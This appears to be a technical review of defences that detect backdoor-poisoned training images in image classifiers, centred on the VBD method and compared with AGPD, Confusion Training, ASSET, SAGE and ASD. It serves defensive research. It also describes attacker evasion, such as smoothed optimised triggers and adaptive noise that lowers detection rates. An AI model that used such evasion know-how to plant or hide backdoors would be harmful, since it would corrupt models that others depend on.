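The projection works when single pixels do not because it combines the signal from many gradient values. Suppose the trigger adds the same amount to *n* values of the gradient, and the noise at each value is independent. The projection then separates poisoned from clean images √*n* times as well as any one of those values does. If the signal is half a standard deviation at each value, a 3 by 3 square, with 27 colour values, gives a separation of 2.6 standard deviations, and a trigger over the whole image gives about 28. A single-pixel trigger gains little from the projection, but the network has to concentrate its whole response on that pixel.

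Chan and Ong also prove a bound on the number of misclassified images. The bound falls as the signal gets stronger and as the poisoned share rises, but it contains unspecified constants, so it does not predict an error rate. The assumption that clean gradients are pure noise is also doubtful, because real dogs share features. Chan and Ong's pictures of the leading direction are more reassuring, because the direction resembled the trigger when the class contained poisoned images but not when they left those images out.

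### Results on nine pairs of classes

Chan and Ong tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, using nine pairs of classes. In each pair, the attacker takes images from the base class and relabels them as the target class. For each pair they ran one attack that laid a picture from another data set over the whole image at 20% opacity, and one that recoloured a single pixel. Each attack added 500 poisoned images to the target class's 5,000 clean ones.

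To find the target class, they fitted the two-part mixture to every class and measured the distance between the two parts. The target class had the largest distance in all 18 attacks, usually by a wide margin. The margin was narrower when trucks were relabelled as birds with the overlay, with a distance of 0.0156 for birds, the target class, and 0.0096 for trucks.

Within the target class, accuracy depended heavily on the label used in the loss. The table gives averages over the nine pairs, calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix.

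| Trigger | Label used in the loss | Poisoned images found | Clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image overlay | target class | 77.5% | 97.2% |
| Whole-image overlay | base class | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| Single pixel | target class | 85.6% | 96.8% |
| Single pixel | base class | 94.8% | 99.2% |

With the base class and the overlay trigger, the method would find about 465 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 40 clean ones. The lowest share of poisoned images found in any single result was 84.4% with the base class and 61.6% with the target class.

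Chan and Ong explain that a truck relabelled as a bird differs from other trucks only by the trigger. Comparing bird with truck therefore concentrates the gradient on the trigger, while comparing bird with other classes spreads it over real features such as wings.

The formula for the loss supports this. The loss is cross-entropy, so its gradient with label *y* is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the gradient of logit *y*. For a poisoned image, the network gives nearly all the probability to the target class. With the base class as the label, the loss gradient is therefore almost exactly the gradient of the target logit minus that of the base logit. With the target class as the label, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder that mixes comparisons with every other class.

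The first of these equals VBD's margin whenever the base class has the highest other logit. VBD can therefore get the better comparison for each image separately, without identifying the base class. This is useful in the all-to-one attack on airplanes, where the poisoned images come from every class and have no single base class. It depends on the simple poisoned model still ranking truck second for a stamped truck, and a network that does badly on the real task will often rank another class second.

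Chan and Ong compared their method with Activation Clustering, an earlier defence that groups images by the values inside the network. It found fewer than half of the poisoned images in four of the nine overlay attacks, and only 6.4% in one of them. They suspect that classes as similar as cats and dogs produce similar internal values, with or without a trigger. To repair the model, they added the recovered signal to images of the other classes, gave the poisoned images their original labels back, and retrained for one pass over the data. This raised the model's accuracy on triggered images of the base class from at most 16.6% to between 81.4% and 98.2%.

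These results are good evidence that input gradients contain the trigger, even in a full-size network with 95% accuracy. They do not carry over directly to VBD's attacks, because they depend on treating the smaller group of images as poisoned. That works when 500 of 5,500 images are poisoned, but in the airplane example 5,000 of 9,500 are, so the rule would keep the poisoned images and discard the clean ones.

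A trained detector avoids this problem because it learns from the stamped examples which kind of gradient belongs to a poisoned image. It also has a better way to deal with noise. Chan and Ong weight the 3,072 values by one fixed direction that they estimate without labels. VBD's detector is trained on thousands of images both with and without the stamp, so it can learn to ignore the parts of the gradient that vary for other reasons.

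### Gradients inside the network

AGPD, one of the detectors that Aseervatham and colleagues compare with VBD, takes the derivative with respect to the network's internal values, or activations. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) observe that a backdoored network maps poisoned images and clean images of the target class to similar activations, because it has to give both the same label. The two kinds of image look very different at the input, so they should reach those activations from different directions, which the gradient with respect to the activations should reveal.

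A layer of the network produces a stack of channels, each a small map of the image. AGPD takes the gradient of the logit for the image's given label with respect to these maps and averages it over all positions to get one number per channel. It then measures the angle between this list of numbers and the list for a reference image of the same class that the defender knows is clean.

To identify the target class, AGPD finds the image whose gradient is at the largest angle from the reference, then scores the class by how differently its images' gradients align with the two. A class whose gradients all point the same way scores near 0, and a class with two opposed groups scores up to 2. AGPD uses the layer where the contrast is strongest and flags classes that score far above the median. When every class is a target, no class stands out, so Yuan and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 0.3 instead.

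Within a flagged class, each image gets the closeness score

(1 − cos *F*) / [(1 − cos *F*) + (1 − cos *R*)]

where *R* is its angle to the clean reference and *F* its angle to the farthest image. An image 10° from the reference and 80° from the farthest image scores 0.98. An image 85° from the reference and 5° from the farthest image scores 0.004. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05, finds the new farthest image, and repeats until none are left. It then goes back to the stretch of rounds in which the scores changed least. By then most poisoned images should be gone and the removal of clean ones should not have begun in earnest.

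The clean reference identifies the poisoned group, whichever group is larger. With one clean image per class instead of the usual ten, AGPD still found more than 90% of the poisoned images in many of the attacks that Yuan and colleagues ran, and additional clean images mainly reduced false alarms. VBD has no clean reference, and its stamped images can serve as a reference only if the recovered pattern is correct.

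Because AGPD averages over positions, it cannot show where the trigger is, but it also does not need the trigger to stay in one place or keep one shape. Yuan and colleagues report good results against several attacks that fit the trigger to each image, which VBD does not attempt to detect. AGPD has to search through the layers of a full-size network, and they name the computation this requires for large models as the main limitation. On CIFAR-10 the whole procedure took about five minutes.

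The VBD paper doesn't compare gradients with pixels, but they made a similar comparison between gradients and activations. They measured how well poisoned and clean images separate with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups. For a BadNets attack, the best layer scored 0.529 with activations and 0.664 with their gradients. For a blended attack, it scored 0.485 and 0.696. Gradients can therefore separate the two groups better than the values they come from, at least inside a ResNet18. This has not been tested at the input of a network with one or two layers.

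A detector can also use gradients with respect to a network's weights. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters fine-tuning data for language models, examines the gradient of the output layer's weights for each training example.

### Clean airplanes and weak networks

The detector's hardest task is to separate poisoned airplane images from clean ones, but its first training examples include no clean airplane images. VBD leaves out the airplane class at that stage because the class is suspect and VBD cannot separate its clean images from its poisoned ones. The detector therefore learns how a trigger changes the gradients of images from other classes, such as trucks and cats.

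Real airplanes differ from both kinds of training example. They activate units that respond to wings and sky, and these units add their weights to the gradient of the airplane margin. The other half of the margin, the highest other logit, is often truck for a truck, stamped or not, but might be bird or ship for a real airplane. A detector that has learned to associate strong support for "airplane" with poisoning could flag real airplanes as poisoned. The problem is worse if the recovered pattern includes some sky, because the stamp then activates some of the same units as real airplanes. VBD later trains the detector on images from the suspect class that the detector itself has labeled, so a detector that starts with this mistake also learns from wrong labels.

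Detection also depends on the simple poisoned model having learned the trigger. If it has not, no unit switches on in response to it, and stamped and plain images have nearly the same gradients. No detector can separate them by gradient, even if the square is visible in the pixels. If the model has learned only part of the trigger, the gradient shows only that part, which is less of a problem because every poisoned image contains it.

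VBD takes both the recovered pattern and the gradients from the same network, so a flaw in that network can make both misleading. Suppose the network has learned to associate a bright upper edge with airplanes, and VBD recovers that edge as the pattern. Stamping it onto trucks changes their predicted labels, so the pattern passes the attack-success test. It also clearly changes the gradients, so the detector learns to separate stamped from plain trucks almost perfectly. Its accuracy measures how well it recognises the recovered pattern, and would be just as high if no attacker had poisoned the data. A detector that reads pixels would learn the same wrong pattern, but the defender could test it on images without relying on the faulty network again.

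## What is the detector trained on?

VBD makes the positive examples for its pattern detector by stamping the recovered pattern onto images from other classes. These synthetic positives differ from the attacker's images, and the difference grows as the trigger gets fainter.

### The network and its examples

The pattern detector is nearly the same network as the smallest simple poisoned model, with one convolution layer followed by a fully connected layer that combines the filter responses from every position. Aseervatham and colleagues make three changes. They replace the softmax output, which gives a probability for each class, with a sigmoid, which gives a single number between 0 and 1. They add dropout before the fully connected layer. Dropout sets random values to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They also remove batch normalisation,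 which rescales the network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. They do not explain this last change. One possible reason is that half the examples in every training batch carry a stamp, so the averages would not suit a real class with a different share of poisoned images.

For the airplane detector, each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of images with other labels, such as trucks and cats.
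2. For each image, draw a random opacity between 0.1 and 1 and stamp a copy with the recovered pattern at that opacity.
3. Compute the input gradients of the original and the copy with the simple poisoned model.
4. Label the original's gradient 0 and the copy's gradient 1, and update the detector.

Both gradients come from the same truck and differ only because of the stamp, so learning to tell trucks from cats doesn't help the detector. VBD draws a new opacity for each image on each pass, so one truck yields 20 different positives over the 20 passes that Aseervatham and colleagues use. All the images come from the held-out fifth of the data. In the airplane example, that leaves at most 8,100 images with other labels, some of which VBD sets aside for validation and testing.

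The VBD paper's text says that VBD uses the other classes, but its pseudocode contradicts this. Algorithm 3, as printed, removes every image whose label differs from the suspect class, which would leave only the airplanes. More than half of the detector's "clean" examples would then carry the attacker's trigger. The "not equal" sign should probably be "equal".

### How synthetic positives differ from real ones

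In a blended attack, the recovered pattern already mixes the trigger with average background, so stamping it at partial opacity dilutes the trigger a second time. The calculation below, which is not in the VBD paper, assumes that all 20 suspects are poisoned and the mask is correct.

Suppose the attacker blended a trigger of value *p* at opacity *a*, and the original pixels under it average *m*. The recovered pattern is then

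(1 − *a*)*m* + *ap*

Stamping it at opacity *b* onto a new pixel *z* gives

(1 − *b*)*z* + *b*(1 − *a*)*m* + *abp*

The trigger has weight *ab* in the synthetic positive and *a* in a real poisoned image. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 1, its weight in the synthetic positive ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. The two weights are equal only when the stamp is at full opacity (*b* = 1).

The middle term is a patch of average background, which real poisoned images do not contain. It can reverse the effect of the stamp. For example, VBD would recover a grey of 187.5 from a white trigger at 50% opacity. This grey darkens a pixel of 200, which the attacker's trigger would brighten to 227.5. The last column of the table shows how often this reversal happens if pixel values follow a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 60. The averages assume that VBD draws opacities uniformly between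 0.1 and 1.

| Attacker's opacity | Trigger weight in synthetic positives | Average weight | Pixels that a white trigger's stamp darkens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.055 | 41% |
| 20% | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.275 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.55 | 0% |

Dilution probably does little harm for an opaque trigger. The recovered pattern has the right colour, and the trigger is at least as strong in the attacker's images as in any synthetic positive. A detector that has learned to recognise weaker versions should also recognise the full one.

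The weak stamps give the detector some contradictory examples. Suppose the simple poisoned model responds to the trigger only at half its real strength or more. Stamps with an opacity below 0.5, about 44% of them, then leave the gradient unchanged, so the training data contains identical gradients labelled both 0 and 1. For every 100 originals there are 44 such copies, so the detector's best output for these gradients is 44/144, or 0.31. This would stay below 0.5 unless every stamp failed, because there would be fewer failed stamps than originals. The faint stamps therefore make the detector less certain about clean images without making it flag them all.

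At 10% opacity the problem is worse. Nine-tenths of the recovered pattern is average background, and in four out of ten images it darkens a pixel that a white trigger would brighten. A pattern that passes the attack-success check must have some effect at full opacity, but that effect may come partly from the flat grey patch. The detector would then learn to recognise gradients that the attacker's images do not produce, because those images keep 90% of their original texture.

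A defender could try to undo the blending, though VBD does not. Blending shrinks the variance under the trigger, so the defender could estimate *a* by comparing that variance with the variance in other classes, then calculate *p*. With 20 suspects and the same normal approximation, estimates of a true opacity of 50% would typically fall between about 43% and 59%, which is close enough to be useful. For a true opacity of 10%, they could fall anywhere from zero to 26%. The correction would therefore work best for moderately visible triggers.

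### When the "clean" examples are poisoned

In the all-to-one attack, every poisoned image has the label "airplane", so all images with other labels are clean. An all-to-all attack poisons images in every class. If the attacker has poisoned 10% of each class, about 10% of the images that VBD uses as clean examples for the airplane detector contain a trigger.

In the experiments by Aseervatham and colleagues, a poisoned image labelled "truck" contains the truck trigger, which has its own position. The label 0 is therefore still correct for a detector that looks for the airplane trigger, and learning to ignore the other triggers may even help the detector.

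Some labels would be wrong if all classes shared one trigger, as in the handwritten-digit attack by Gu and colleagues. For every 100 originals labelled clean, 10 would contain the trigger the detector is meant to find. If 56 of the 100 stamped copies also activate the simple model's response, correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one. A network with one or two layers might not be able to learn such an attack, however, because the label it must predict would depend on the image as well as the trigger.

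### Training on invented triggers

Positive examples can come from invented triggers as well as recovered ones. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) used invented triggers to train a detector to recognise the traces that many kinds of trigger leave in an image.

They look for these traces with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe gradual changes in brightness, and fast waves describe sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Natural photographs consist mostly of slow waves. A white square adds fast waves because it has sharp edges. Zeng and colleagues argue that laying one picture over an unrelated one also increases the differences between neighbouring pixels.

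The researchers made positive examples by adding one of five things to clean images: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint copy of another image from the data set. They chose sizes and positions at random. For CIFAR-10, they trained the detector on 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images, then tested it on triggers that were not in the training set. Half of the test images were clean, so readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from the reported accuracy.

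| Detector on CIFAR-10 | BadNets found | Blended found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads frequencies | 90.5% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| Reads pixels | 1.4% | 30.9% | 1.9% |

The transform can be reversed, so the pixels contain the same information as the frequencies, but the transform affects how easily a detector can learn a rule that also works for unfamiliar triggers. This comparison supports the general idea of transforming an image before giving it to a detector. It doesn't show whether VBD needs gradients, because VBD's detector looks for one known pattern in one known place, which is much easier to do from pixels than recognizing unfamiliar triggers.

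CIFAR-10, the harder case, also needed a larger network than face photographs. On CIFAR-10, a detector without hidden layers found only 28.4% of the BadNets images, even with frequencies as input. Zeng and colleagues needed six convolution layers and about 292,000 parameters to exceed 90% on every attack they used to choose the network. A detector without hidden layers was enough for face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have many more high-frequency values.

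With a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the detector's precision depends on how many images are poisoned. If the attacker blended a trigger into 5,000 of 50,000 images, this detector would find about 4,815 of them and wrongly flag about 1,035 clean ones, for a precision of 82%. With only 500 poisoned images, precision would fall to about 30%.

The detector needs many clean images to train on, but they don't have to come from the suspect data set. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on CIFAR-10 would work on GTSRB, a data set of German traffic signs. It found 96.2% of the blended images but also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. They then trained it further on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies. This reduced false alarms to about 17% and left detection above 95% for most attacks, but detection of blended images fell to 45.7%. They attribute the fall to the large difference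 between the two data sets. On a set of Chinese traffic signs, the CIFAR-10 detector found 92.0% of blended images after similar further training, and a detector first trained on German signs found 98.9%. The detectors still flagged about a quarter to a third of the clean Chinese signs.

Qi and colleagues independently tested a frequency detector and got similar results. The detector caught 90.7% of blended images on CIFAR-10 with a 0.8% false alarm rate, but on German traffic signs it flagged about 34% of clean images in most tests, including one with no poisoned images. It caught only 6.1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned by WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture instead of adding a pattern.

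Zeng and colleagues also showed how an attacker could avoid the detector. They searched for a pattern that pushed images toward the target class, smoothing it after each step of the search. This trigger worked 97.9% of the time on German traffic signs, and the detector found only 55.3% of the images that carried it. After they added examples of the smooth trigger to the detector's training data, detection rose to 85.5%.

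Zeng and colleagues' attempts to repair the CIFAR-10 detector are relevant to VBD's random opacities. After training on ordinary patterns blurred with a filter, the detector recognised those patterns with 95.7% accuracy but missed other blurred patterns and the optimised smooth trigger. When trained on the optimised trigger, it found an average of 89.4% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. Zeng and colleagues explain that the detector saw images with the optimised trigger as the closest to clean ones, so learning to separate them also separated the easier cases. VBD's faint stamps may help in the same way if the recovered pattern is right.

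### Wrong labels and opposing objectives

Another approach uses the suspect images themselves and changes how a network learns from them. Qi and colleagues' method, Confusion Training, has the same aim as VBD's simple poisoned model, but it uses a full-size ResNet18 and actively prevents the network from learning the real task.

They first train the network normally on the suspect data, then continue with two batches at each step. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other, called the confusion batch, comes from a small reserve of clean images with random wrong labels. The network minimises

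[loss on suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on confusion batch] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more. A clean truck in the suspect data teaches the network to answer "truck", while trucks in the confusion batch teach it to answer anything else. No image in the confusion batch carries the trigger, so nothing contradicts the association between the trigger and "airplane". At the end, the defender flags every image for which the network still predicts the given label.

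Qi and colleagues draw new wrong labels at every step, because a large network could otherwise memorise the confusion batch and learn the suspect images as well. They exclude the true label from the draw because a network that guessed at random would match the given label of 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and training it against the true label can reduce false alarms below that level. They repeat the procedure several times, each time discarding the images with the highest loss, so poisoned images make up a growing share of the remaining data. The reserve doesn't need human labels, since the network from the first step can supply them.

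On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found all the BadNets and blended images, with false-alarm rates of 1.0% and 1.6%. It found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on that data set. It did better than the frequency detector in the same experiments, including on attacks such as WaNet that leave few sharp edges.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a small trusted set of clean images, but trains a detector network by alternating between two opposing objectives. One step makes the network's raw outputs for the trusted images as equal as possible across classes by minimising their variance. The other step increases the network's loss on images from the suspect data. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the trusted images, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects the poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

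The cancellation works poorly when few images are poisoned, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean ones. Pan and colleagues solve this with an inner detector that selects the most suspicious images in each batch. It is a small network with 128 hidden units that takes the outputs of an ordinary backdoored model as input. They train it to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for every image in the suspect batch, including the clean ones.

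This works despite all the wrong labels. Suppose each batch has 100 images, 10 of the suspect images are poisoned, and the inner detector can't distinguish a clean suspect image from a trusted one. Of the 190 clean images, 90 have the label 1, so the best output for them is 90/190, or 0.47. Poisoned images appear only with the label 1, so their output can approach 1. VBD's detector gets its clean and positive examples by stamping, whereas this one learns from real poisoned images that haven't been identified, but needs a trusted set.

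Pan and colleagues gave their detector, ASSET, 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images without labels. Over seven attacks, it found an average of 95.8% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. Confusion Training, which they gave the same 1,000 images, found an average of 83.5% and wrongly flagged 5.0%. The gap in detection came almost entirely from Narcissus, an attack that uses 25 poisoned images and a trigger that resembles real features of the target class. ASSET found 92% of those images, while Confusion Training found none.

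They also varied the number of images with a blended trigger and counted how many remained after each defence.

| Poisoned images among 50,000 | Left by Confusion Training | Left by ASSET |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 500 | 16 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 33 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3,659 | 13 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 8 |

Pan and colleagues suspect that Confusion Training failed at the high poisoning rates because its settings had been tuned for low ones. They count a detector as failing if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images in the data, because they found that this many could still give the attacker a success rate above 30%. By that standard, a detector needs to find at least 99.4% of the 5,000 poisoned images in the airplane example.

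ASSET is weaker against an attacker who knows the networks the defender will use and adds noise to the poisoned images to lower their loss. With this noise, detection fell from 99.5% to 60.6% for BadNets but stayed at 98.1% for the blended attack. BadNets detection was 99.7% when the defender used a different network from the one the attacker expected.

### Starting from real poisoned samples

Both methods need a clean set that contains no poisoned samples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose pixels had been altered but whose labels were correct. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made the frequency detector perform worse than a random baseline. Han and colleagues argue that an inspection careful enough to certify clean images will also uncover some poisoned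 ones, and that the defender should use those too.

SAGE needs 22 checked images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. It trains no classifier on them, because a network would simply memorise so few examples. Instead, Han and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, to give similar internal values to images of the same class. They then compare each suspect image with the 22 checked ones and calculate

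poison score = total weight of the poisoned examples / total weight of all examples

where an example's weight grows exponentially with its similarity to the suspect image. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, the poisoned examples must have ten times the average weight of the clean ones to reach that score.

Most of the tests involved attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these made up less than 1.1% of the data set. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. When the clean examples included the same number from each class, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images, compared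 with 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose the examples at random.

Backdoors were harder. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. SAGE reduced the success rate of a blended attack from 93.8% to 46.2%, and that of a BadNets attack from 89.7% to 27.2%. Confusion Training only reduced them to 56.8% and 80.7%, but it did better against Narcissus, reducing its success rate to 9.9%, compared with 13.1% for SAGE. Confusion Training failed completely against Narcissus in Pan and colleagues' tests, but Han and colleagues poisoned 500 images instead of 25, which gave it much more of the trigger to learn.

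None of these experiments covers VBD's usual case, where the attacker also changes the labels. But they suggest an addition to VBD that would take little effort, which is to have a person check the 20 suspects from each flagged class for real poisoned samples. An opaque white square on a truck labelled "airplane" would be easy to confirm, and the wrong label would be a clue even if the square were too faint to see. The confirmed images would give the detector a few positive examples with the attacker's colour and opacity.

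## How does the self-training loop work?

The airplane detector's synthetic examples come from other classes, but the images it has to sort are labelled "airplane". Only those images contain the attacker's own version of the trigger. Nobody has marked which of them are poisoned, so VBD uses the detector's own predictions as the poisoned-or-clean labels and trains the detector on these images alongside the synthetic examples.

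### Labels from the classifier's own predictions

Aseervatham and colleagues take this technique from *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), which applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits. For each unlabelled image, Lee took the digit with the highest predicted probability and used it as if it were the true label. Lee recalculated these pseudo-labels at every update of the network's weights and minimised

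loss on labelled images + α × loss on pseudo-labelled images

Each loss is an average, so the balance between the losses depends on the weight α, not on the number of images in each group. Lee kept α at 0 for the first 100 epochs (passes over the data), then raised it steadily to 3 by epoch 600. A high weight would disrupt training even on the real labels, while a very low one would make little use of the unlabelled images. Pseudo-labels reduced the test error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled digits, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000.

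Self-training benefits from the unlabelled images as a group, because a label copied from the network's own output adds no new information about the individual image. Training on a predicted label makes the network more confident in that prediction. The network can be confident about nearly every image only if the boundary between its classes runs where there are few images. If the true classes form separate clusters, such a boundary is likely to fall between them.

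Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In Lee's experiment with 600 labelled digits, pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy on the unlabelled images from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Lee therefore calls the method equivalent to entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) proposed in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. They multiply the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data by a weight, add it to the training loss, and treat self-training as the case where the weight is 1.

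Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimisation on two artificial classes. Across 75 set-ups, adding unlabelled examples reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%. A classifier given every label averaged 10.4%. The unlabelled examples helped mostly when the classes overlapped little. In VBD, the two classes are the gradients of clean and poisoned images. A faint trigger should separate them less clearly than an opaque one, so the loop probably helps least with faint triggers, which are also the hardest to detect.

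VBD also uses pseudo-labels under less favourable conditions than Lee did. Lee's labelled and unlabelled digits came from the same collection, but VBD's labelled examples include no airplanes. If the detector misclassifies a cluster of real airplanes, the loop gives the whole cluster the wrong label.

### VBD's schedule

The loop runs inside the detector's ordinary training.

1. For the first few epochs, VBD trains the detector only on originals and stamped copies from the other classes.
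2. At the end of the warm-up, it runs the detector on every image in the suspect class and records the answer, 0 for clean or 1 for poisoned.
3. In the next epoch, it trains the detector on these pseudo-labelled images together with new stamped copies.
4. After each epoch, it discards the old pseudo-labels and labels the whole suspect class again.
5. After a preset epoch, it stops relabelling and continues training on the last set of labels.

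Suppose training lasts 20 epochs, numbered 0 to 19, and the defender sets labelling to start at 4 and end at 15. The pseudocode labels the class after every epoch strictly between 4 and 15. The detector therefore trains on synthetic examples alone in epochs 0 to 5, on labels that are redone after each epoch in epochs 6 to 14, and on the labels from epoch 14 in epochs 15 to 19. The values 4 and 15 are invented, because the VBD paper names both settings but gives no value for either. It refers readers to the released code for parameters it leaves out.

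The simple poisoned model stays the same throughout, so each suspect image has one fixed gradient. Only the detector and the labels change between epochs. The loop can therefore move the detector's boundary to fit real airplanes or the attacker's true colour, but it cannot make a trigger visible in the gradients if the simple poisoned model never learned it.

The VBD paper's text and pseudocode imply different weights for the pseudo-labels. In the text, VBD adds the pseudo-labelled images to the training set. In the airplane example, about 1,900 pseudo-labelled images would then make up about a tenth of each epoch, alongside up to 16,200 synthetic examples. The pseudocode instead combines the entire pseudo-labelled set with every batch. A batch of 256 images gives 512 synthetic examples, so the 1,900 pseudo-labelled ones would make up 79% of each update. Unlike Lee, the VBD paper mentions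 no weight to correct for this. A defender reproducing the method should first check which version to use, because the choice determines whether the synthetic examples can still correct the detector after the loop starts.

Aseervatham and colleagues publish no run without self-training, so their results do not show how much the loop contributes, if anything. Testing this would only require training the same detector for the same 20 epochs on synthetic examples alone.

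### What each choice does

The warm-up has to be long enough for the detector's first labels to be mostly right. But training lasts only 20 epochs, so a long warm-up leaves less time for relabelling. It also fits the detector more closely to the recovered pattern, including any errors in its colour or shape.

VBD's pseudo-labels appear to be hard, meaning 0 or 1, as Lee's are. Soft labels, which keep the detector's probability, would train the detector very differently. With a sigmoid output and the usual cross-entropy loss, training moves the detector's raw score for an image in proportion to the label minus the output. If the detector outputs 0.7 and the soft label is also 0.7, the difference is zero and the image has no effect until the detector changes. With a hard label of 1, the difference is 0.3, so training moves the score toward "poisoned".

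Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation both push an output above 0.5 toward 1, but the same calculation shows that they do so with different strengths, so they are not strictly equivalent. The entropy column below uses the formula *p*(1 − *p*) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the output, with a weight of 1.

| Detector's output | Push from a hard label | Push from entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|
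| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With hard labels, the images the detector is least sure about have the most influence, whereas entropy minimisation gives them almost none. A confidence threshold has a similar effect to entropy minimisation, because it leaves out every image whose output is neither high nor low enough. Grandvalet and Bengio describe self-training as labelling only the examples the classifier was confident about in the previous step. The VBD paper mentions no threshold, and its pseudocode labels the whole class, even an image with an output of 0.55.

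Replacing all the labels after each epoch lets VBD correct mistakes. An airplane image that the detector wrongly labels as poisoned after epoch 5 can go back to clean after epoch 6. If the loop never withdrew labels, that mistake would be permanent. However, images near the boundary may switch back and forth, so the detector would be training on labels that keep changing. Aseervatham and colleagues say they repeat the relabelling to make the labels stable. Freezing the labels afterwards lets the detector settle, but it also fixes any remaining mistakes in place.

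### How many of the unlabelled images are poisoned?

The share of poisoned images in the suspect class varies greatly between VBD's experiments. The figures below are calculated from the experimental set-up and are not results from the paper. They assume that poisoned images replace the originals and that the held-out fifth is a random sample.

In an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, 53% of the target class is poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes, the attack puts 10,000 poisoned images into a class with 450 clean ones, so 96% of the class is poisoned. In an all-to-all attack on either data set, 10% of every class is poisoned. The VBD paper's threat model describes an attacker who adds poisoned images without removing the originals, which would change these shares to 50%, 95% and 9%.

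Positives always make up half of the synthetic examples, so the warm-up gives the detector no information about these shares. The last two columns show the results for a detector that mislabels 5% of clean images and 5% of poisoned ones.

| Attack | Clean images | Poisoned images | Wrong among "poisoned" labels | Wrong among "clean" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 900 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
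| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-one | 90 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 900 | 100 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-all | 90 | 10 | 32% | 0.6% |

The quality of the detector's labels varies from good to poor across experiments. In the all-to-one attack on Tiny ImageNet, more than half of the images it labels clean would carry the trigger, but the 2,000 poisoned images would still supply 1,900 correct labels to offset these errors. In the all-to-all attacks, nearly a third of the images it labels poisoned would be clean, with few correct labels to offset them.

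A better cut-off would depend on the poisoned share. If the detector's outputs were accurate probabilities for an equal mix of clean and poisoned images, an image would be more likely poisoned than clean when its output exceeded 1 minus the poisoned share. This cut-off is 0.47 for the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, 0.04 for the all-to-one attack on Tiny ImageNet and 0.90 for the all-to-all attacks. The defender does not know the share in advance, although an unusually large class would be a clue. The pseudo-labels could be used to estimate it after the first round, but the paper does not describe doing this.

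### Loops that re-split the whole data set

Several other defences repeatedly divide a data set into clean and suspect parts. Most of them do this while training a full-size classifier, so the network that sorts the images changes along with the labels.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from ten clean images per class. Its method, ASD, puts these images in a clean pool and the whole suspect data set in a polluted pool. It then trains a ResNet18 on both, using the given labels for the clean pool and the network's own predictions for the polluted pool. This way, an attacker's "airplane" label on a truck image stamped with the trigger does not teach the network to answer "airplane" while the image is in the polluted pool. On CIFAR-10, the clean pool grows in three stages.

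1. Up to epoch 60, ASD adds the images with the lowest loss in each class, a few more at a time.
2. From epoch 60 to 90, it fills the clean pool with the lowest-loss images in the whole data set, regardless of class.
3. From epoch 90 to 120, it makes a copy of the network, trains the copy for one epoch on all the data with the given labels, and selects the images whose loss fell least. It then discards the copy.

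In ASD, a low loss is a sign that an image is clean, whereas VBD treats high confidence as a sign of poisoning. VBD's small network has learned the trigger, but ASD's network has learned mainly from trusted labels, so a truck stamped with the trigger and labeled "airplane" has a high loss. The third stage reverses the test because some clean images are hard to classify and have losses as high as those of the poisoned ones. During one epoch of ordinary training, the copy learns the trigger quickly and the hard clean images slowly.

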